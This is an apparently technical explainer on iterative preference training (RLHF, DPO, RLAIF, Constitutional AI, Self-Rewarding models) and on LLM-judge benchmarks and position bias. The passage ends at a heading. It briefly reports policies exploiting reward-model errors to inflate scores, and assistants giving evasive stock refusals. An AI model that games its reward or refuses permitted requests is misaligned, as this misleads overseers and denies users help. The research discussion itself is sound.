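# Iterative preference learning with language-model judges: RLAIF, Self-Rewarding language models and RLHF Workflow

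## How preference training works and why its data go stale

Iterative preference learning improves a chat model by comparing its own answers. The model in training, called the policy, answers a set of prompts several times. A judge marks some of the answers as better than others, and training makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. The improved model then answers again, and the cycle repeats. The method grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. In RLHF, people judge the answers. Because people are slow and expensive, researchers increasingly use an LLM judge instead, which is a second language model prompted to judge the answers.

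The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three kinds of training that follow a model's initial training on raw text. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to follow instructions and answer in the right format. Preference training targets style and the qualities that people recognise but struggle to define. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the newest of the three, trains the model on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics. Preference training attracted most of the field's interest in early 2023, but it is now one stage among several.

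### From example answers to a score

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that this is limited because somebody has to write the good answers, and because there is no single correct text to copy for qualities like tone or tact. Comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one.

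Their running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another said it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advised checking a recent source. The user preferred the Ramaphosa answer. The result is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. The chosen answer was more correct, more cautious and much longer, and the label does not show which of these differences led the user to choose it.

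To learn from many such pairs, nearly everyone uses a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a hidden score r, the reward, and makes the chance of winning depend only on the gap between two scores:

```
P(a beats b) = σ( r(a) − r(b) )        σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
```

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to both scores leaves the probability unchanged, so pairs can reveal only differences in reward, not its absolute level. The Bradley-Terry model also simplifies preferences by assuming that all judges share one scale of quality, and it cannot represent a judge who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *RLHF Workflow* that the model may miss some of the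 complexity of human preference, but they use it because it has worked.

A reward model is a network that learns these scores. The usual construction takes a language model, removes its last layer and puts in its place one that outputs a single number. For each pair, with a chosen and b rejected, training then minimises

```
reward-model loss = − log σ( r(a) − r(b) )
```

The loss is close to zero when the chosen answer scores far above the rejected one, and it grows steadily as the rejected answer's score rises further above the chosen one's.

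Once the reward model is fitted, the policy is trained to score as high as it can. The scores become less reliable as training continues, because the reward model is reliable only on answers similar to the ones it was trained on. Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic demonstrated this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They split their human comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained policies against one reward model and graded them with the other. The two scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. Beyond that point, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the held-out one, so part of the apparent progress came from the policy exploiting errors in the reward model.

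The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for straying from a reference model, normally the SFT model the policy started from. Write p(y) for the probability that the policy gives answer y to a prompt, and q(y) for the probability that the reference model gives it:

```
maximise   average of r(y)  −  β · KL(p ‖ q)
           KL(p ‖ q) = average of log[ p(y) / q(y) ]
           (both averages over answers sampled from the policy)
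```

The second term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the policy and the reference model agree and grows as the policy favours answers the reference model would rarely give. The coefficient β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. Classic RLHF optimises this objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples answers, scores them and makes a small update to the policy, many thousands of times. PPO is hard to tune, and it keeps four large networks in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a network that estimates expected reward.

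### DPO, and why it needs no reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution. For a single prompt it rearranges to

```
β log Z  −  β · KL(p ‖ p*)        p*(y) = q(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z
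```

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities p* add up to one. The KL divergence is never negative, and it reaches zero only when its two distributions coincide, so the best possible policy is p* itself. In words, p* is the reference model with its probabilities tilted towards high-reward answers. A small β makes the tilt steep.

As it stands the formula is no use for training, since Z is a sum over every text the model could possibly write. But it also works in the other direction. Solved for the reward, it reads

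```
r(y) = β log[ p*(y) / q(y) ]  +  β log Z
```

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the gap between two rewards, and Z is the same for both answers to a prompt. Subtract one reward from the other and Z disappears. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that two language models can compute. So there is no need to fit a reward first and a policy afterwards: put the policy in training, p, where p* stood, and insert the gap into the reward-model loss. The result is the DPO loss:

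```
DPO loss = − log σ( β log[ p(a)/q(a) ]  −  β log[ p(b)/q(b) ] )
```

The first log-ratio measures how much more likely the policy is than the reference model to give the chosen answer a, and the second measures the same for the rejected answer b. Their difference, times β, serves as the reward gap. The sigmoid σ turns it into the probability that a wins, and the minus log makes the loss large when that probability is low. In effect the policy is its own reward model, hence the paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*.

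At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are 0, the predicted chance that a wins is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, the value Dong and colleagues use, and training brings the log-ratios to +4 and −6. The implicit reward gap is then 0.1 × 10 = 1, the predicted chance is 73% and the loss is 0.31. To predict a win with 95% confidence, the log-ratios would have to differ by about 29. With β at 1, a difference of about 3 would be enough, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to its reference model.

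Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The update has a weight between 0 and 1, which is largest for pairs the policy still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without this weight could cause the language model to degenerate.

The loss also has a weakness. Log-ratios of −10 and −20 give exactly the same loss as +4 and −6, although in the first case the policy has become less likely to give either answer. Lambert says that in practice both probabilities tend to fall, with the rejected answer's falling further. The lost probability may go to answers that appear in no pair and that nobody has judged.

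DPO avoids the need for a reward model only in the training step. The better answer in each pair still has to be chosen, and one of the three recipes below uses a reward model to do this. DPO is also not clearly the strongest method. According to Lambert, several controlled comparisons put it slightly behind reinforcement learning, but its simplicity keeps it in wide use, and the choice of data usually matters more than the choice of algorithm.

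### Why the pairs go stale

Basic DPO is offline, meaning it trains on a fixed set of preference pairs collected beforehand, and its loss depends only on the answers in that set. If those answers came from the SFT model, then at first they are ones the policy might well give, so raising or lowering their probability changes the answers it tends to write. As training goes on, the policy starts to write different answers, which the dataset has no preference labels for. Many public datasets have this problem from the start because their answers come from other models.

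To show how far the policy drifts during RLHF training, Dong and colleagues cite a figure in Bai and colleagues in which the average density ratio p(y)/q(y) between the trained policy p and the starting model q rises above exp(25), or about 72 billion. On average, an answer from the trained policy would be that many times less likely to come from the starting model. Dong and colleagues conclude from this that a dataset collected in advance is unlikely to be enough for learning the best policy.

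The number is less extreme than it looks because these ratios are for whole answers. The figure plots the square root of the KL divergence against reward, and a KL divergence of 25 (a 5 on that axis) already implies an average ratio of at least exp(25). But spread over an answer of 300 tokens, a log-ratio of 25 makes each token only about 9% more likely on average. A policy that has drifted this far may therefore still write recognisably similar answers, about which the old pairs are at least somewhat informative.

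The runs behind the exp(25) figure used PPO with a penalty coefficient of 0.001, so weak that Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be unnecessary. A DPO run at β = 0.1 has a coefficient a hundred times larger. However, the gap of 29 between log-ratios calculated above is of the same order as the shift in those runs. A policy can achieve much of that gap by making rejected answers less likely, which barely changes what it writes. The exp(25) figure is best read as an illustration from one laboratory's reinforcement-learning runs.

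Bai and colleagues ran a more direct test in the same Anthropic paper, training two 52-billion-parameter policies with identical settings and equal amounts of data. One used about 44,000 comparisons from the original collection. The other used about 15,000 from that collection, 15,000 between answers that an early reward model had picked out as good, and 15,000 between answers from policies that the team retrained and redeployed roughly every week. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixed data. This supports refreshing the data, but it does not isolate the effect of staleness, because the newer answers were also better. They were also harder to tell apart. The final reward model matched the human choice 74% of the time on the original data and 67% on the newest.

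Preference training can be useful without fresh pairs, which contradicts any strong version of the staleness argument. Lambert contrasts two schools of thought about synthetic pairs. The team behind Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, held that some of the answers must be on-policy, meaning sampled from the current policy. The Delta Learning view is that the difference in quality between chosen and rejected answers matters more than their origin. Two open models from 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, were trained in line with this view. Both took their chosen answers from the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3 and their rejected answers from the 0.6-billion-parameter version, and neither used the policy's own answers. Whether fresh pairs improve results enough to justify collecting them has to be settled by experiment.

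### The loop

The remedy for staleness is to collect new pairs from the policy as it changes. One pass, or round, has four steps:

1. **Sample.** The current policy answers each prompt several times, with some randomness so that the answers differ.
2. **Judge.** An LLM judge or a reward model scores or ranks the answers.
3. **Pair.** For each prompt, a better answer becomes the chosen one and a worse answer the rejected one. Some recipes slip a teacher answer, written by a stronger model, in among the candidates.
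4. **Train.** The policy trains on the pairs, and the next round samples from the result.

Using DPO in the fourth step of the loop gives iterative DPO. A single pass over data collected beforehand is offline training. Training is semi-online if the pairs change every so many updates, and online if they change at every update. Bai and colleagues used "online" more loosely to describe their weekly retraining.

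Three recipes have shaped most of the later work, and they differ in who judges and when the data change. *Constitutional AI* (2022), an early precedent for machine-made labels, used human labels to train Anthropic's models to be helpful and AI feedback to train them to be harmless.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) follows the same procedure as RLHF, but an outside language model provides the preference labels. These labels are collected once to train a reward model. During reinforcement learning, the policy then generates new answers at every update.

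In Self-Rewarding language models, the policy grades its own answers, so the judge changes whenever the policy does. Each round produces a new batch of preference pairs.

Dong and colleagues trained the reward model in RLHF Workflow on public preference data, then kept it fixed through three rounds of iterative DPO. The policy generated new response pairs in each round.

### Measuring a policy and a judge

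Most of the reported gains are scores on three tests of chat quality, all graded by a language model. If a policy was trained with an LLM judge, learning a preference that the judge shares with the grader will raise its scores even if its answers are no better.

AlpacaEval 2.0 consists of 805 instructions. The tested model and a fixed baseline, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, answer each one. GPT-4 Turbo also acts as judge, estimating the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the raw win rate, and a model as good as the baseline gets 50%. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that the raw win rate is easy to change. The baseline model's win rate fell to 22.9% when they told it to be concise and rose to 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

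The correction fits a regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from which model answered, the difference in length between the two answers, and how hard the instruction was for the baseline. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of the score if both answers had been equally long. With this correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same two instructions. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, an improvement just short of conventional statistical significance. The correction does not adjust for other matters of style, such as lists and headings.

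MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing and coding. GPT-4 marks the answer in each turn out of 10, and a model's score is the average of its 160 marks. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the benchmark, reports a score of 8.99 for GPT-4 itself, so strong models have similar scores near the top of the scale.

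Arena-Hard separates leading models more clearly than MT-Bench does. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, used GPT-4 Turbo to filter 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and kept 500 demanding ones. A judge compares each answer with a baseline model's on a five-point scale, once in each order to cancel any bias towards the answer it reads first. The resulting 1,000 verdicts per model are converted into a win rate against the baseline. In Li and colleagues' comparison of 20 leading models from April 2024, Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of model pairs with non-overlapping confidence intervals, compared with 83.2% for length-controlled AlpacaEval and 22.6% for MT-Bench. A small gain on MT-Bench is therefore weak evidence that a model has improved. The plain Arena-Hard win rate does not correct for answer length.

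*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tests the judge instead of the policy. Each prompt comes with one good and one bad answer, and the reason for the preference is something a person can verify, such as a bug or a wrong fact. The score is the share of cases in which the reward model rates the good answer higher, so guessing gives 50%. The four main sections are Chat, Chat Hard (trick questions and near misses), Safety and Reasoning.

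A high RewardBench score does not guarantee a good training signal. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores had become associated with worse results after RLHF. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced a harder successor, *RewardBench 2*, and found that models score about 20 points lower on it but that its scores closely track later training results. Part of the drop is due to the format. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which still uses the test, reports that most of its 1,865 cases have one good answer and three bad ones, so random guessing scores only 25% on them.

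The last measure is a judge's pairwise agreement with humans, the probability that the judge and a randomly selected person pick the same winner on a randomly selected question. Zheng and colleagues found 85% agreement between GPT-4 and human experts on the first turn of MT-Bench, and 81% among the experts themselves. Those figures exclude ties. With ties counted they are 66% and 63%, so an agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how ties were treated. Agreement also rose from about 70% for evenly matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Two answers sampled from the same policy are usually close in quality, so a judge's agreement with people inside the loop is likely to be nearer 70%.

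## RLAIF: labels from an outside model

In RLAIF, an outside model labels the preference pairs. The term comes from *Constitutional AI*, which used AI labels only for harmlessness. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) then tested in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* whether a model's labels could replace human ones entirely.

### Constitutional AI: written principles in place of human harm labels

Anthropic's earlier assistant, trained on human labels alone, often gave stock refusals to sensitive questions because crowdworkers had rewarded them. The team wanted an assistant that would refuse harmful requests and explain why, and whose rules they could change without collecting tens of thousands of new labels. So they wrote a "constitution" of 16 short principles and used it in two stages.

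The first stage starts with a model trained by RLHF only to be helpful, which would go along with most requests. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. The team then prompted the same model to criticise its answer using a randomly chosen principle and to rewrite the answer. The rewritten version called the hacking an invasion of privacy and advised against it. The model did four rounds of critique and rewriting for each of 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, of which people wrote 42,496 and a language model wrote the rest. The team then trained a pretrained model to reproduce the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones. The first rewrite produced most of the improvement. The critiques were often inaccurate, and for large models, asking for a rewrite without a critique worked nearly as well.

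AI labels enter in the second stage. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate pretrained model received the conversation, a principle such as "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?", and the two answers as options (A) and (B). The probabilities it assigned to the two options, scaled to add up to one, became the label. The team mixed the resulting 182,831 harmlessness comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained one reward model on the mixture, and ran reinforcement learning as usual.

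Soft labels, which keep the probabilities (say 0.7 and 0.3), worked much better than hard labels of 1 and 0. When the labelling model reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, and the trained policy gave more extreme answers. Clamping the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6 helped. Drawing a new principle for each comparison also helped, giving a more robust reward model than using one principle throughout.

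Crowdworkers judged the policy trained on AI harm labels more harmless than one trained on human harm labels, and it was almost never evasive. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels, though. The AI-labelled policy started from the model fine-tuned on rewritten answers, while the human-labelled one started from a plain pretrained model. The human harm labels were also collected when the instructions to crowdworkers probably favoured evasive answers, whereas raters in the final test were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. This put the human-labelled policy at a disadvantage. With too much training, the AI-labelled policy became harsh towards users, or added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to hostile prompts.

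### From two answers to one label

Lee and colleagues at Google ran a cleaner test. They had a language model relabel three public datasets of answer pairs that people had already labelled. The team trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a separate policy. The first dataset holds about 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The other two, from Anthropic, each hold over 40,000 comparisons of assistant replies, one labelled for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. The policy was PaLM 2 XS, the extra-small member of a Google model family from 2023. The judge was the much larger PaLM 2 L, which had been trained to follow instructions but not specifically to judge.

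The judge's prompt opens with instructions and may include a few worked examples. Then come the text and the two candidates, and the prompt breaks off just where the verdict belongs:

```
[what makes a good summary; answer 1 or 2]
Text - ...
Summary 1 - ...
Summary 2 - ...
Preferred Summary=
```

Lee and colleagues did not have the judge write out a verdict. They read off the log-probabilities l1 and l2 that it gave to the tokens "1" and "2" as the next token, and applied a softmax, which turns the two numbers into shares:

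```
P(1) = e^l1 / (e^l1 + e^l2)        P(2) = 1 − P(1)
```

If the judge gives "1" a probability of 0.48 and "2" a probability of 0.12, with the rest spread over other tokens, normalizing over the two answers gives 0.8 and 0.2. Recording only that the judge preferred the first summary would lose its degree of confidence.

The order of the candidates can affect the judge's preference, so the judge scores every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. The label is the average of the two results. If summary A gets 0.8 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the label is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B.

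The judge can also reason before it chooses, which takes two calls. In the first, the prompt ends with a request to consider the coherence, accuracy and coverage of each summary and explain which is better. In the second, the judge receives the original prompt, its own explanation and the usual ending, and the softmax gives the label. For harmlessness, the prompt asks the judge to pick the more harmful response instead of the better one.

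### Training on the labels, and where the procedure stops

A soft label needs a small change to the reward-model loss. With t as the label's probability that answer a is better, the loss becomes

```
loss = − t · log σ( r(a) − r(b) )  −  (1 − t) · log σ( r(b) − r(a) )
```

When t is 1, the second term vanishes, leaving the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, which keeps falling as the reward gap grows. When t is 0.6, the loss is lowest at a gap of log(0.6/0.4), about 0.4, and rises on either side. The reward model therefore learns to separate the answers only as much as the judge did. Lee and colleagues describe this step as a form of distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one.

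The reinforcement learning step uses REINFORCE, an older and simpler method than PPO. The policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and a second network, the baseline, predicts the expected reward. If the score exceeds the prediction, training raises the probability of every token in the answer in proportion to the difference. If the score is lower, training reduces those probabilities. The objective weights the reward by 0.95 and the KL penalty for diverging from the SFT model by 0.05.

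This canonical form never refreshes its labels. In these experiments the labelled pairs came from public datasets, so even at the start of policy training the reward model had learned only from other systems' answers. Lee and colleagues mention periodically retraining the reward model on the latest policy's answers as a remedy, which they call iterative RLAIF, but regard it as time-consuming.

Their alternative is direct-RLAIF, which drops the reward model and consults the judge on every answer during reinforcement learning. The prompt asks for a score from 1 to 10 for a single answer. As with the pairs, the method uses probabilities instead of the written reply:

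```
score = 1·P(1) + 2·P(2) + ... + 10·P(10)
```

If the judge assigns probability 0.2 to a score of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, the weighted average is 7.1. A final step rescales this score to between −1 and 1 to produce the reward, which is about 0.36 if the rescaling is linear.

Direct-RLAIF is online and has no reward model that could become outdated. The judge never changes, though, so a policy can still learn to exploit its errors. The procedure also moves the judge's computation into the training run. The standard runs make eight passes over roughly 117,000 Reddit training posts, which would require more than 900,000 calls to the judge. Lee and colleagues used the small PaLM 2 XS as the judge to keep the computation manageable. Other researchers have since tried online AI feedback with pairwise judgments made during training instead of scores.

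### What the experiments found

Human raters ranked the policies' answers to about 2,000 prompts, with three raters per prompt and no ties allowed. For harmless dialogue, they marked each answer separately as harmless or harmful, since many pairs were equally safe. The table gives win rates for the other two tasks, before and after a correction for length.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, equal length |
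|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against SFT | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF against SFT | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |
| RLAIF with a judge of the policy's size, against SFT | 68% | 59% | – | – |
| Direct-RLAIF against SFT | 74% | 65% | 66% | – |
| Direct-RLAIF against RLAIF with the same small judge | 60% | 56% | – | – |

The main result, in the third row, is that raters had no significant preference between the policy trained on AI labels and the one trained on human labels. In harmless dialogue, 88% of RLAIF's answers were rated harmless, against 76% for RLHF and 64% for SFT. A model that refused every request would score 100% on this measure, a problem the Anthropic team had tried to address in its own tests.

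The length correction affects the gains over SFT more than the comparison with RLHF. RLAIF summaries averaged 164 characters and RLHF summaries 161, against 132 for SFT, and people tend to favour longer summaries. Lee and colleagues corrected for this with a regression on the ratio of the two lengths, similar to the one behind length-controlled AlpacaEval. The correction cut RLAIF's margin over an even split with SFT from 21 points to 9, so extra length accounted for more than half of its apparent gain on summaries. RLAIF and RLHF remained tied because their summaries had lengthened by about the same amount. On a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither method improved meaningfully on SFT after the correction. Any gain over SFT also depends on how good the SFT answers were, so a stronger teacher at that stage would have left less to gain.

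Lee and colleagues noticed that RLHF summaries sometimes included plausible but invented details, such as an age for the post's author, while RLAIF summaries sometimes had run-on sentences. These differences were not significant in a blind rating of 70 examples. Training a reward model on both kinds of label did no better than using human labels alone (summaries were preferred to SFT's 71% of the time with both kinds and 74% with human labels, also not a significant difference).

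The same-size experiment gave the most surprising result. PaLM 2 XS matched the human label on summaries only 62.7% of the time, yet a policy trained on its labels beat SFT 68% of the time and, after the length correction, did exactly as well as the policy trained on PaLM 2 L's labels. A separate experiment suggests that label quality does matter. It compared two policies that differed only in the prompt given to the judge, with agreement rates of 76.1% and 78.0%, and raters preferred the policy with the better labels 59% of the time (55% at equal length). The two results are hard to reconcile, because a two-point difference in agreement seemed to matter more than a fifteen-point one. Noise between runs or rating sessions probably explains some of this, since the standard RLAIF recipe beat SFT 71% of the time in the main comparison and 67% in the prompt experiment. Lee and colleagues say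 that two policies are too few to settle how much agreement matters.

Reward-model accuracy was an even worse guide to policy quality. On all three tasks, reward models trained on AI labels matched held-out human preferences less often than those trained on human labels, by as much as 8 points on helpfulness, yet they produced policies that were as good or better. In the experiment with two prompts, the losing policy was trained with the more accurate reward model (77.9% against 74.2%).

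Direct-RLAIF beat ordinary RLAIF 60% to 40% with the same small judge. Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons: the policy learns directly from the judge's scores rather than through a reward model, and there is no reward model to become outdated as the policy changes. A third reason may be that the judge scores one answer at a time, which avoids the strong order bias PaLM 2 XS showed when comparing two candidates. On helpful dialogue, the judge was a frozen copy of the checkpoint the policy started from, so training on the model's own scores produced a policy that beat that checkpoint 66% to 34%.

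### What makes a judge agree with people

Lee and colleagues tested their prompts on 3,000 to 4,000 labelled pairs per task. These are the shares in which PaLM 2 L agreed with the human label:

| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instruction | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Basic, with two worked examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Basic, with reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
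| Detailed instruction | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, with eight worked examples | 69.8% | – | – |

Most of these differences are small. Each figure has a standard error of 0.7 to 0.9 points with this many pairs, so a one-point gap between prompts is weak evidence by itself that one is better. Reasoning helped on summaries with either instruction. Worked examples helped only for harmlessness, and using eight of them lowered the score on summaries by nearly 8 points. Lee and colleagues also tried ten different single examples, in case they had picked a bad one, and none beat the prompt with no example.

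The judge's 78% agreement with human labels is slightly above the rate at which the people who labelled the summary data agreed with one another, which the OpenAI researchers who built the dataset estimated at 73% to 77%. The comparison favours the judge, because Lee and colleagues kept only the summary pairs on which the human label was highly confident, and those pairs are easier to judge.

The size of the judge had a much larger effect than its prompt. Agreement on summaries fell from 78.0% with PaLM 2 L to 73.8% with PaLM 2 S and 62.7% with PaLM 2 XS. In canonical RLAIF the judge labels each pair only once, so using a large one is usually practical.

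Self-consistency, which samples several chains of reasoning with some randomness and averages their verdicts, made the labels worse. With 16 samples, agreement on summaries dropped from 78.0% to 76.2% at a low temperature (the setting that controls randomness) and to 72.8% at the highest. Lee and colleagues guess that randomly sampled reasoning is worse than the model's single most likely chain. The effect is not universal, since the Anthropic team had found a small benefit from averaging five samples on 438 comparisons of its own.

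Reasoning helps some newer models more. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared small Qwen 3 models answering directly and after a long reasoning trace. On the RewardBench test, reasoning raised the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter model by 10.5 points for 1.8 times the computation. Seven worked examples added 4.5 points for about 8 times the computation, and taking the best of several verdicts added about 1 point. Reasoning raised accuracy from 77% to 96% on the Reasoning section, where answers can be checked, and from 60% to 79% on trick questions, but by only 1 point on ordinary chat, where the model already scored 95%. This variation may explain why Lee and colleagues saw so little benefit on summaries, which leave less to work out. On safety questions, a written rubric beat reasoning, 95% to 88%. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion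 parameters, scored below 50%, worse than chance, on trick questions and safety, with or without reasoning.

### Position bias, then and now

Each model judged pairs of summaries in both orders. PaLM 2 L chose the same position both times for 18% of pairs, PaLM 2 S for 21% and PaLM 2 XS for 56%. In those cases, PaLM 2 L picked the first candidate 94% of the time, while the two smaller models nearly always picked the second.

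Averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders can recover its preference even when position bias is strong. Suppose the judge would favour answer A by log-odds of 1, a probability of 73%, but position adds 3 to the log-odds of whichever answer comes first. A then gets 98% when it comes first and 12% when it comes second. The average is 55%, which is well below 73% but still favours A. Recording only which answer the judge picked in each order would have produced a tie. This may partly explain how a judge as erratic as PaLM 2 XS could train a decent policy, although Lee and colleagues did not test it.

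Whether position bias is still a problem depends on the judge and what it is judging. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench pairs in both orders and measured how far the first position's share of wins departed from one half. The departure ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which chose one position in about 69% of its verdicts. Small and cheap models were generally more biased, but GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.013 and the full GPT-5.4 scored 0.083. Norman and colleagues switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so the figures may not hold for judges that reason first.

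Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found less bias, at most 0.04 across five judges. One of the five was Gemini 2.5 Flash, for which Norman and colleagues measured 0.125. The difference is probably due to Soumik's test, in which the judges saw two identical answers and could declare a tie. With real pairs, a tie is seldom such an easy choice.

Position bias seems stronger when models judge summaries. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on pairs of machine-written summaries from SummEval, showing each pair in both orders. Order affected the verdict for 908 pairs. The model chose the second-listed summary both times in 794 of these and the first-listed both times in one. Norman and colleagues had found only a modest bias of 0.041 in the same model on MT-Bench. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the verdict failed to reverse along with the order for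 76.2% of pairs with Llama 3 8B, 44.4% with Qwen 3 4B and 25.3% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

Anyone building a loop should therefore measure the bias on their own prompts by swapping the order of the responses. Repeating the comparison in the same order will not reveal it. Qwen 3 8B was both the most biased and the most repeatable judge in Norman and colleagues' test, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992.

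Swapping also combines well with other measures. Soumik merged a rubric and step-by-step reasoning into one prompt, ran it with the responses in both orders, and recorded a tie when the two verdicts disagreed. Agreement with human labels on 400 MT-Bench pairs rose by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71.0%, the best result of any configuration. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were too small to distinguish from chance. Humans labeled some of the pairs as ties, so part of the gain may come from recording disagreements as ties.

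### What a label costs

Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that an AI label cost about 6 cents and a human label 67 cents. They based the AI figure on GPT-4's list price, although PaLM 2 did the labelling. Each call used 830 tokens of prompt and 61 tokens of reasoning, and each pair of summaries needed two calls, one for each order. The human figure assumed a rate of 11 cents per 50 words for reading a post and two summaries, 304 words in total. It left out the cost of training the annotators.

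AI labels have become much cheaper since then. At the April 2026 list prices that Norman and colleagues collected, the same 1,660 prompt tokens cost about 0.4 cents with GPT-5.4, against 5 cents with GPT-4 in 2023. Output tokens cost extra, and a long reasoning trace can cost more than the prompt. Soumik's two-order evaluations cost about 0.1 cents each with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.5 cents with Claude Sonnet 4. The price of human labels has not fallen similarly. Lambert puts one human preference at a dollar or more as of 2026, sometimes above $10 per prompt, and an AI preference at under a cent. The gap is smaller for simple work such as classifying a short comment, which takes far less reading than comparing two long answers. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, a label cost 8.3 cents from a crowdworker and 0.1 cents from GPT-5.2.

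Human labels are still used even though AI labels cost less. Lambert describes human labels as noisy but not very biased, and AI labels as biased but not very noisy. Noise averages out over a large dataset, but the policy can learn a consistent bias in the labels. Some later work sends the hard comparisons to people and the rest to a model, and companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. Lambert advises beginners to start with AI feedback and expects larger operations to add human labels eventually.

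## Self-Rewarding: the policy grades its own answers

RLAIF shares a limit with RLHF: the judge usually stays the same while the policy changes. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) wanted a judge that improves along with the policy. They reasoned that a reward model trained on human preferences may never judge much better than people do, and that a frozen one learns nothing further during training. So they had one model both answer prompts and grade the answers. Grading is itself an instruction-following task, so a model that gets better at following instructions might also get better at grading, and then label the pairs for its next round of training more accurately.

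In the version presented at the ICML conference in 2024, the team from Meta and New York University softens the argument a little. They acknowledge that developers can also update a reward model by collecting new human labels, but still claim that a self-grading policy can improve its judge without them.

### Teaching one model to answer and to grade

The experiments started with the pretrained version of Llama 2 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023. Two sets of seed data came from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. The first set, used to train the model to answer prompts, contained 3,200 English prompts, each with its highest-ranked answer. A model fine-tuned on this set alone served as the SFT baseline.

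The second set trained the model to grade answers. Open Assistant has several ranked answers for many prompts, but no scores out of five and no written reasons for the rankings. Yuan and colleagues had the SFT baseline write both, and kept its gradings only where the scores put the answers in the same order as the human ranking. Many of the scores were 4, so they discarded some of those to make the set less lopsided. That left 1,630 gradings for training and 541 for testing.

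One of these examples is a graded answer to "Who are you?" in which a person replied that they were an enthusiastic human pretending to be an assistant. The answer gets only one point, for relevance, with a comment that it isn't written from an AI assistant's perspective.

Fine-tuning Llama 2 on both sets together produced the first model, M1. The extra grading examples did not make its ordinary answers worse. M1 won 30.5% of head-to-head comparisons against the SFT baseline and lost 30.9%, with the rest tied. Yuan and colleagues call M1 the first iteration, although it has had no preference training. M2 is the model after one round of the loop, and M3 is the model after two.

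### One round

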